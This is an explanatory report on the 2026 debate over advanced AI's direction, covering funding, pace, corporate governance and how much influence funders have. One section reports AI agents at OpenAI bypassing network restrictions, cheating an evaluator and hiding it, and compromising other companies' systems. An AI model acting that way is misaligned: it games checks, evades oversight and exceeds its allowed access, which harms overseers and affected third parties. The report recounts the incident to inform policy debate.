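# How companies, investors and governments debate the direction of advanced AI

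## Who funds advanced AI and which choices are in dispute

Advanced AI means today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and the more capable ones their developers are trying to build. A handful of companies develop it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Funders, including venture investors, chip makers, charities and states, provide capital and computing power. Policymakers (legislators, officials and heads of government) decide what the law requires of the companies and their funders.

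Companies, investors and governments disagree about the societal direction of advanced AI, meaning the choices that affect people outside the companies: how fast to develop it, what uses to allow, how much authority AI systems should hold, and who shares in the gains. Their roles overlap. Google builds its own models, but it also invests in its competitor Anthropic and rents it computing power. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that governments regulate companies they also depend on for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes.

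### Why the money comes from outside

A company trains a model by running very large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, and then needs more chips to serve its customers. Data centres take years to build, so the company has to reserve this computing capacity, known as compute, long before it knows what its models will earn.

Anthropic offers the most detailed figures because it must disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) summarises the company's amended prospectus of 2 November 2026, which lists purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after 30 September. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion. Four quarters at that rate would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the amount due,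 and the company must also pay salaries.

Growth eases the problem but does not remove it. Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half between the second and third quarters, yet its $974 million operating profit became a $567 million operating loss, largely because it took on $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

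Anthropic has spent little of its outside money on past losses. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) used the original October filing to count $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. This money mainly backs the company's future commitments, but it would cover only a small part of the $895.4 billion total. About $213.8 billion of the commitments carry termination rights or depend on conditions that may not be met, so the firm commitments are closer to $680 billion.

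### Who the funders are

- Cloud companies rent out computing power and also buy stakes in their tenants. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, while Amazon caps its own stake at 12%.
- Chip companies lend and invest. Broadcom's $42 billion of notes cover the rent on Anthropic's chips, at 9% interest that compounds instead of falling due in cash. Nvidia, a major supplier of AI chips, announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.
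- Venture investors and sovereign funds buy shares before a company lists. Both kinds of money went into Anthropic's $30 billion round of February 2026, which the US investment firm Coatue led together with GIC, the fund that manages Singapore's reserves.
- Public shareholders come in at the listing. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, Anthropic filed in October to join the Nasdaq exchange, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on technology investing, expected OpenAI to follow in 2027. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, cites the size of the market that Anthropic was describing ahead of its listing: $30 trillion.
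- Donors mattered most at the beginning. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. Charities also hold shares, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes those of two charities.
- Governments pay mostly as customers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a small sum beside the others here.

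A cloud company may buy shares in an AI company that then spends the cash on renting the cloud company's data centres. The cloud company records the rent as revenue and holds a stake in its tenant, so it gains on both if the tenant grows fast and would lose on both if the tenant collapsed. Anthropic has promised three cloud companies a minimum of $276.2 billion, of which $121.3 billion goes to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes these sums even if it never uses the capacity, though Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds that it pays only as the suppliers deliver.

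A funder's expected influence on a decision is how much its likely actions change the probability of that decision, compared with the funder being absent. This must be calculated separately from the size of the funder's stake, because a funder with a large stake may have little influence.

### The choices in dispute

Which uses to permit is the most familiar of the four disputed choices. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) names cyberattacks and bioterrorism as the misuses to prevent. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, thinks companies stoke fears of extinction to avoid discussing harms such as autonomous weapons. The two concerns would cost funders very different amounts, because a company gives up almost no revenue by refusing to help build a bioweapon but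 loses a government customer by refusing weapons work.

Authority concerns what an AI system may do without a person's approval, and whether anyone can stop it. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. Under it, the models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the shutdown rule is right for the machine but say it leaves open which people control the shutdown switch and who decides to use it. In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly over the broader question of whether humans should ever hand decision-making power to AI.

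Public statements about the gains from AI are vague. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised President Trump that "everybody wins in the AI race of America" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). Amodei lists serious economic disruption among the risks. Neither remark addresses how the proceeds would be divided. Some funders already have contracts that set what they receive, down to the interest rate, but workers whose jobs are taken over by AI systems have nothing comparable.

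The remaining choice, pace, produced the largest public argument of 2026.

### The September 2026 argument over pace

Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of control during training and testing at OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives".

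Amodei published his essay a few days later, over the weekend of 12 September. His first reason for slowing down was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was the OpenAI incident. He worried that within six to twelve months, a group of agents that behaved just as badly but were more capable might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

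His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
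3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei ruled out a halt to training. He wanted companies to take enough time to align their models, or make them reliably do what people intend, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He had rejected such a delay in 2023 because he thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. The case for delay therefore depends on how well researchers use the time.

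Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and committed OpenAI to the same first step. In remarks collected in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), he wrote that progress would remain rapid but that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be", and he conceded that safety measures have significant costs. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay's direction without making a similar commitment. Musk replied, "Dario is right", and Hassabis said that details still had to be worked out.

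Huang disagreed, saying at a conference on 15 September that a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He saw no need for new laws and called the choice between speed and safety a false one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that companies already have an incentive to align their agents because customers will not want agents that fail to do what they ask. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, reports that he gave the example of Meta delaying its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without first calling on anyone else to do the same.

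Zuckerberg's argument is good for harms that a customer notices but much weaker for harms to anyone else. The incident that prompted the debate was of the second kind, since Hugging Face had not asked OpenAI's agents for anything. Delaying a product launch is also a smaller step than slowing research, because work on Muse's successors could continue while Muse's release was delayed.

Trump told Huang "The whole thing is a hoax" in a phone call that Huang played to a conference audience on 14 September. He also dismissed the slowdown campaign as politically motivated or a Chinese scheme, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). Huang was milder, praising Coxon's courage but calling predictions of the end of the world unscientific. At the United Nations the following week, Trump said the United States "rejects" global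 attempts to regulate AI.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, asked the companies to regulate themselves. "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI," he said, because the country would lose its edge to China, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026). Nobody quoted so far had asked for a moratorium, but his concern about China also applies to a slowdown. Amodei shared enough of that concern to want any pacing to preserve the American lead.

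Others thought Amodei's plan too timid. On 30 November he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined possible legislation and gave a first figure for Anthropic's own restraint. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to seek a deal with China. In Lifland's view, making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead would allow.

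### Why the companies said they could not slow down alone

The argument is that a company that pauses while its rivals continue may lose years of work and its place among the leaders without making the world safer, because the rivals build the same systems anyway. If every company reasons this way, all of them move faster than any of them thinks wise. Competing countries face the same problem.

Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* observed that the limits on progress Amodei proposed in September depended on the whole industry acting. Anthropic told prospective shareholders much the same in October. By Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus commits Anthropic to the evaluators and leaves the rest of pacing to industry-wide agreement. It also describes recursive self-improvement, the process that alarmed Amodei in his essay, as something the company must achieve or lose to its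 rivals.

OpenAI also supported working with other companies, with or without government support. But an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly can look like a cartel forbidden by antitrust law, which is one reason Amodei wanted government help. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

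Each company can slow its own work but not that of its rivals. The 14-day rule is a very small unilateral slowdown. It is unclear how far behind a company will let itself fall before its rivals slow down too.

### What funders stood to lose or gain

Suppliers have the clearest reason to dislike a slowdown. Companies that train fewer large models may need fewer chips, and Scribner notes Nvidia's enormous stake in AI's continued success. The cloud companies have more protection because Anthropic owes them minimum payments even for capacity it doesn't use, but that protection depends on Anthropic's ability to pay. If slower progress reduced its revenue, Anthropic would still owe those payments, and Google's $30 billion could become harder to draw because it is tied to revenue targets.

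People disagree about whether slower progress would reduce revenue. Amodei, speaking at the same conference as Huang, said companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value possible from existing technology. If he is right, sales could grow for years on present models, and funders would lose little. But the prospectus's warning about rivals suggests that slowing down would hurt sales.

Funders could also gain from a slowdown, since an accident that destroyed public trust or brought in harsh emergency laws would damage all their holdings at once. A slowdown that bound every company might also preserve their current positions in the race, which Karpf notes Amodei's company was winning. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still thinks he is the wrong person to set the pace.

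The investor Michael Burry was harsher, calling the campaign self-serving, saying that danger warnings work as hype before a listing, and suggesting that the campaign could mask slowing growth. Later figures show that growth did slow, but not that the campaign was meant to hide it. Anthropic's nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, against $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third. Quarterly growth therefore fell sharply, from roughly 150% to 47%, though 47% is still very high by most companies' standards.

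Rosenbacke and colleagues make the strongest claim: capital "bets on speed", so funders will not let the companies slow down. The contracts do give funders a motive to resist a slowdown, but a motive is weaker evidence than the power to block one. Suppliers also disagreed among themselves. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, which sells computing power to Anthropic, endorsed broader outside testing and warned companies to take the time to make AI safe.

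### Private and public discussion

Nadella did so in an internal memo, which the press then obtained. Much of the argument over pace took place in private. Outsiders learn only what a participant passes on, deliberately or not, from closed meetings, boardrooms and messages. When the discussion takes place in hearings, published essays or open forums, they can hear the reasons for themselves and hold the speaker to them later.

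The debate in September was partly public, through Amodei's essay, the replies on social media and the conference speeches. The talks about collective action that Altman hinted at in an interview were private, as was Amodei's dinner with Trump on 27 September. Two days later, on the date of the White House accord on AI, the White House held a lunch for the heads of AI companies and their suppliers. Johnson had promised that the lunch would address the companies' responsibility for safety and what role, if any, the government should have. The guests ABC News could confirm beforehand all ran technology companies.

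The same person often speaks both in private and in public. According to Parekh (2026), in a December issue of *AI*, Huang briefed two House committees behind closed doors on 1 December 2026 and was due to appear in public before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. Someone following only the Senate hearing could not tell whether the House members had heard the same case.

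## Estimating funders' influence inside AI companies

Investors' power over AI companies is likely to vary by company, type of decision and timescale, according to *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs*, a 2024 research proposal from an AI safety training programme. A useful estimate therefore has to specify all three. The proposal also questions the common assumption that investors would make a company keep building when its executives think it should slow down, because investors regularly fail to prevent ruinous mistakes at companies they own. Its example is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

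### The calculation

Start with a decision that could go either way, such as whether a company will release a certain model before it finishes the safety tests. Then list the channels through which a funder could affect it:

- votes at shareholder meetings, including votes on resolutions
- board seats, or the right to fill them
- contractual vetoes, such as a right to approve new share issues
- staged payments, which arrive only if the company meets agreed targets
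- control of computing power
- the threat to sell shares or to stop buying them
- the threat to hire the company's staff away

Lobbying and campaign money affect the company from outside, through the law, and need a separate estimate. For each channel on the list, the funder's expected influence is the probability that the funder will use it on this decision, multiplied by how much that would change the probability of the outcome.

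In a hypothetical case, a company has a 40% chance of releasing a model early if nobody presses it. One funder has a 30% chance of threatening to withhold its next payment, and the threat would raise the chance of early release to 70%. The funder's expected influence is 0.30 × (70 − 40), or 9 percentage points, which brings the overall chance of early release to 49%. This is smaller than the 30-point effect of the threat itself because the funder will probably never make it.

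Executives may also act on a funder's wishes before the funder says anything. Suppose the chance of early release is 40% without the funder and 45% when the funder exists but keeps quiet. The funder then adds 5 points in the 70% of cases where it keeps quiet and 30 points in the 30% where it makes a threat, for an average of 12.5 points. An estimate that counted only explicit threats would miss 3.5 of those points.

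Another correction, often a larger one, lowers the estimate because somebody else might have supplied the money without this funder. If the replacement would have had a 20% chance of making the same threat, the chance of early release would have been 46% without the original funder, whose influence then drops from 9 percentage points to 3. Computing power is harder to replace at short notice than money, so this correction should usually be smaller for a cloud company than for a venture fund.

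Channels also overlap, so it is safer to estimate their combined effect than to add up separate estimates. If threatening to withhold money would raise the probability by 30 points, and threatening to withhold chips would do the same, making both threats would not raise it by 60. If a funder might push for either speed or delay, one of the two products should be negative.

### Why vote share is not voting power

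Votes are the best documented channel of funders' influence and the easiest to misread. Suppose three shareholders own 45%, 35% and 20% of a company, and a simple majority decides. Any two can win together and none can win alone, so the 20% holder has as much influence over the result as the 45% holder.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures each holder's voting power. To calculate it, analysts list every combination of holders that would win a vote. In each combination, they mark the critical holders, any one of whom could turn the win into a loss by leaving. A holder's index is its share of all the marks.

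| Combination | Critical holders, simple majority | Critical holders, 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 35% | both | both |
| 45% and 20% | both | both |
| 35% and 20% | both | none, since 55% loses |
| all three | none | the 45% holder |

Under a simple majority, each holder gets two of the six marks, or one third of the power. With a 60% threshold, the largest holder gets three of the five marks, or 3/5 of the power, and the others get one mark each, or 1/5. The higher threshold helps the largest holder because the other two can no longer win without it. The 35% holder has the same power as the 20% holder under both rules.

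A related measure is more convenient for estimating expected influence. It is the chance that a holder's vote decides the result if the others vote at random. Under a simple majority, that chance is 1/2 for every holder. With the 60% threshold, it is 3/4 for the largest holder and 1/4 for each of the others. Real shareholders do not vote at random. If the two smaller holders always vote together, their combined 55% lets them decide every vote under a simple majority.

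Anyone with more than half the votes has an index of 1, and everybody else has 0, however much they own.

### Altman's removal and return

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, he was set to return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety.

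Counting only votes and board seats would miss nearly all the influence of Microsoft, OpenAI's most important funder. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors owed investors no duty to make a profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes Microsoft's other sources of influence. Microsoft promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees when they were threatening to resign en masse, and it played a central part in the negotiations over Altman's return. It also ran OpenAI's servers, and Altman had once told an interviewer that the company's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off.

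The employees also had money at stake. Outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering marking OpenAI's equity down to zero. A sale of employees' shares went through in February 2024, with Altman back in charge, and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

It is hard to say how much of this was Microsoft's doing. Skilled AI developers could find work anywhere, so the employees' threat to leave would have been credible without Microsoft's offer. But the offer gave them a place to go together. As one commenter on *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs* pointed out, Microsoft could have used the same people to rebuild OpenAI's products as its own property.

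Estimates of Microsoft's influence depend heavily on what would have happened without its intervention. In a hypothetical case where the staff alone had a 60% chance of getting Altman back and Microsoft raised that to 90%, the intervention added 30 percentage points. If the staff would have scattered without it, leaving a 20% chance, it added 70. Both figures assume that Microsoft intervened. An estimate made on 16 November, before the crisis, would have been much lower because it would also have had to account for the chance that such a crisis would arise and that Microsoft would step in.

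This case was about who should run the company. It is good evidence that a funder with no votes can help defeat a board, but weaker evidence that the same funder could have forced the company to release a model it thought unsafe. The employees threatened to resign because they wanted Altman back, and they might not have done so over a release date.

### OpenAI's foundation and Microsoft's stake

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove every director under a memorandum with California's attorney general. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) points out that Microsoft owns 27% but does not appoint the board.

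EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the foundation's equity at about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, with rights to further shares worth another $26.8 billion. At the same price per share, Microsoft's stake would have been worth about $146 billion, slightly more than the foundation's equity, but it gives Microsoft no voting power in choosing directors.

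Before OpenAI releases a model, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release it. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. A funder that wanted an early release would therefore have to persuade Altman without alarming the committee. In the invented example above, a committee that blocked half of early releases would halve the funder's influence, from 9 points to 4.5.

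That discount is justified only to the extent that the committee is independent. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a nonvoting observer. The foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's growth, since most of its paper wealth is OpenAI stock.

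### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to keep investors from controlling the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the trust's lawyers wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, sets out the original plan. The trustees would at first elect one of five directors and eventually three. The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four.

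Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows who else has a say. It sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% together | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
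| T | One share, held by the trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

On general matters, the founders' share has a Banzhaf index of 1, which means it alone decides the vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Anthropic closed the offering on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026), buyers paid $93.5 billion for Class A shares and another $26.0 billion, in a private sale, for Class N shares. Together, they paid $119.5 billion for shares that gave them no power over ordinary votes.

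The exception is when most of the founders cannot agree on how to cast their vote. Their share then follows the split among the Class A votes, and the public shareholders decide. An investor who expects the founders to deadlock on 2% of contested votes (an invented figure) should put even the largest Class A holder's voting influence at no more than 2 points. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained at their company for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so shareholders would have to wait years to replace some directors. The trust would still pick most of the directors.

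Investors had slightly more formal power before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post from early October, lists one director, Yasmin Razavi, elected by the holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy. Certain new share issues triggered protections against dilution for investors unless she approved them. An earlier version of the charter gave investors more power by requiring that some matters, listed in a secret agreement, be approved by either this director or 61% of the board. On a board of five or seven, the trust's bare majority would have been one vote short of 61%. Since the listing, the founders' share has decided the election of every director whom the trust does not choose.

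When loops wrote, one of the four seats that give the trust its majority was also vacant. That left six directors, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties. On the Banzhaf index, Amodei has one third of the voting power on such a board, and each of the other five directors has two fifteenths. With all seven seats filled, each director would have one seventh. The vacancy more than doubled Amodei's formal power without increasing the funders' power.

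It is unclear whether funders could get rid of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's lawyers wrote in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concluded that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. loops found nothing in the charter that would let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that is right, Amazon and Google would have to win over people who work at Anthropic before they could change or remove it.

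The trust's lawyers say that the company may also sue to enforce the trust's terms, as may groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that this protection is one-sided, since shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money but presumably not trustees who let a profitable risk go ahead.

It is still unclear who would decide on an early release. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, and their power lies mostly in choosing directors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule sending such questions to the board. A funder's influence over that decision therefore depends mostly on its leverage over the executives.

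### Money and chips at Anthropic

A threat to withhold money would put little pressure on Anthropic for the next year or so. Its October cash and the proceeds of the November share sales total nearly $250 billion before expenses, more than three times the commitments due in the twelve months after September. The threat would carry more weight over a decade, because Anthropic's commitments over that period far exceed its cash and it will probably have to raise money again.

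Staged payments can give funders influence without any threat. Google's funding of Anthropic is linked to revenue, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts Amazon's commitment at up to $33 billion, part of it tied to milestones. The chance that a signed contract applies is close to 100%, so the estimate depends on how much a given decision would change revenue. A two-week delay would have little effect, but a year's pause might cost Anthropic a payment even if nobody at Google intervened.

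Suppliers of computing power have the most direct influence over an AI company, and one of Anthropic's is a competitor. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX's xAI for a reported $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic can afford that, but it is much less certain to find enough chips elsewhere within 90 days, and a company might well change its plans rather than risk falling months behind its rivals. However, xAI would give up $15 billion a year in rent by ending the contract, which should make it less likely to use the threat.

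### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta through super-voting shares, which carry more votes than the shares the public can buy. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* treats Anthropic's plan to give its founders such shares as part of the same pattern among technology companies. Elon Musk held most of the votes at SpaceX while it was private. If he kept that majority when it listed, outside shareholders at both Meta and SpaceX have zero voting power, in the sense that their votes cannot change the result of a majority vote.

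Neither company has a body above its founder like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. A funder therefore has to persuade one person, so the estimate depends much more on that person's character than on corporate law. At Anthropic, a funder would have to persuade several founders, and to change the board it would also have to contend with the trust.

Shareholders in a founder-controlled company can still sell their shares, which can push down the share price. A lower price makes the founder poorer, cuts the value of employees' stock and raises the cost of new capital. The cost of capital has become more important as AI spending has grown. KSL reported in October 2026 that Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for its AI expansion.

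Investors mostly don't avoid companies that give them no control, which weakens the threat. Figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, which Lichtenberg cites, show that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. The difference may be due more to which founders can get away with super-voting shares than to the shares themselves. Either way, investors who refuse to buy on principle have been giving up good returns, and there has usually been another buyer.

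### Does profit pressure wear the protections down?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the way public companies shed their social commitments "amoral drift". In their model, a bidder offers to buy a clean company and make it more profitable by running it in a dirtier way. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not change the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for it and sell. Directors who want to keep control expect this and adopt the dirtier strategy themselves.

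A takeover of that kind cannot work at Anthropic while the founders' share lasts, because a bidder who bought every Class A share would still have a minority of the general votes and no say over the trust's directors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, written before the listing, is pessimistic for a different reason. AI companies pay their employees and some of their suppliers partly in shares. The chapter calls these people and firms "superstakeholders", because they want profit as shareholders do and can also cripple the company by leaving. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic defended themselves against ordinary shareholders, who were hardly a threat, but not against the superstakeholders.

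*Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs* raises the opposite possibility, that AI companies are now so independent of their investors that what investors want matters very little. Events since 2024 support this view where formal power is concerned. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, Anthropic's largest corporate backers hold mostly non-voting stock, and founders dominate the ordinary votes at Anthropic and Meta. The best evidence on investors' informal power is still the firing and reinstatement of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

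One case supports the superstakeholder theory less firmly than the chapter suggests. The chapter says it can only speculate about what happened, and the employees may have had motives besides money, such as loyalty to Altman or a wish to continue the work. A commenter on the 2024 proposal thought that talent and fascination with the technology might be more powerful than capital. To the extent that employees acted for such reasons, an estimate of funders' influence should exclude the pressure they applied. Staff can also push the other way, as Jacob Coxon did by resigning from Anthropic.

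Much of the remaining disagreement is about timescale. Profit-seeking companies attract more capital and are less likely to go bankrupt, so over many years the survivors will tend to be those that funders like. OpenAI began on donations, then sold stakes with returns capped at up to 100 times the investment. It later argued that donations and capped profits could not cover the cost of what it wanted to build. No single investor had to force any of these steps. If one had declined to invest, another would probably have asked for similar terms.

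Funders as a group can have much more influence than the sum of their separate estimates suggests. Each funder's estimate is low because another could replace it, but a company with no funders could not train a frontier model. "Capital will not allow a slowdown" may therefore be true over ten years while "Google can stop Anthropic from delaying this model" is false. It helps to ask early in a discussion which of these claims a speaker means. Whether funders should have this influence is a separate question.

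The chapter's own remedies aim to change what superstakeholders want. A company could give employees more shares if it avoids accidents and fewer if it does not. But safety is hard to measure, and shares that vest in three years give employees little reason to prevent harms that take longer to appear. The company could also issue a bond that it need not repay if it keeps its social promises. This would let it pay people in cash instead of shares, provided it could find enough buyers.

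### What outsiders cannot see

In early October 2026, Anthropic's trust agreement, voting agreement and investors' rights agreement were unpublished. loops thought some of them might be published during the listing. Each could change the estimate. The voting agreement might oblige the trust to appoint directors in a particular way, and the investors' rights agreement probably gave the preferred investors' director some powers of her own.

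OpenAI has not yet listed, so it does not have to publish a prospectus. Aprill says "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires so little disclosure. Sometimes a counterparty's filing provides information, as when SpaceX's filing made Anthropic's contract with xAI public. Filings do not show private threats or executives' private guesses about what a funder wants.

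When facts like these are missing, the estimate should be a wider range. Suppose the chance of a threat could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, and its effect anywhere from 10 to 40 points. Expected influence then lies between 1 and 20 points, and quoting only 9 would make the estimate seem more precise than it is.

An unpublished veto needs different treatment because it either exists or does not. Suppose a funder's influence is 25 points with a veto and 5 without one, and there is a 30% chance that it has one. The average is 11 points, which is wrong in either case. Giving both figures and the odds is more useful, as is asking the company for the document that would show whether the veto exists.

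## Estimating funders' influence on laws and elections

Funders with no control over an AI company can still try to change the laws it must obey. The calculation is the same as for decisions inside a company, but it is harder for laws because so many people shape them. AI companies and their funders also tend to lobby on the same questions, and most of the evidence does not separate the funders' influence from the companies'.

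### Routes from money to policy

Companies can influence laws most directly by lobbying, which involves paying people to meet legislators, testify at hearings and comment on draft rules. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that the number of people lobbying on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry organisations hired 85% of them.

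Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, American companies and rich individuals have been able to give unlimited sums to super PACs. These political committees may campaign for or against candidates but must stay independent of them. Other groups campaign without disclosing their donors.

People also move between government and industry. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left for a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. It might have had two seats anyway, but hiring a former aide gives a company someone who knows whom to contact in the senator's office.

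Officials depend on companies for information because the companies know far more about their own models and can choose what to share. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees noted that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, when other developers were still releasing such details.

Research funding works more slowly. University researchers often rely on companies for computing power, which draws them towards questions that interest the companies. A company can also fund academics and think tanks that already agree with it, so that officials hear from them more often. An estimate based only on academics who changed their opinions after taking industry money would miss this influence.

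Companies and investors also publish visions of the future. If officials and other businesses plan around a forecast, it can affect policy without anyone asking for a law.

### What experts said in 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, and four from European and British think tanks. One interview was with a group, so they spoke to slightly more than 17 people. They did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a list of ways industry influences policy, invited additions, and asked which mattered most for AI.

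| Mechanism | What it means | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering attention towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, events and testimony | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping what researchers study and which of them get heard | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
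| Status | Officials deferring to executives' prestige or technical reputation | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money and personal benefits | 4 |

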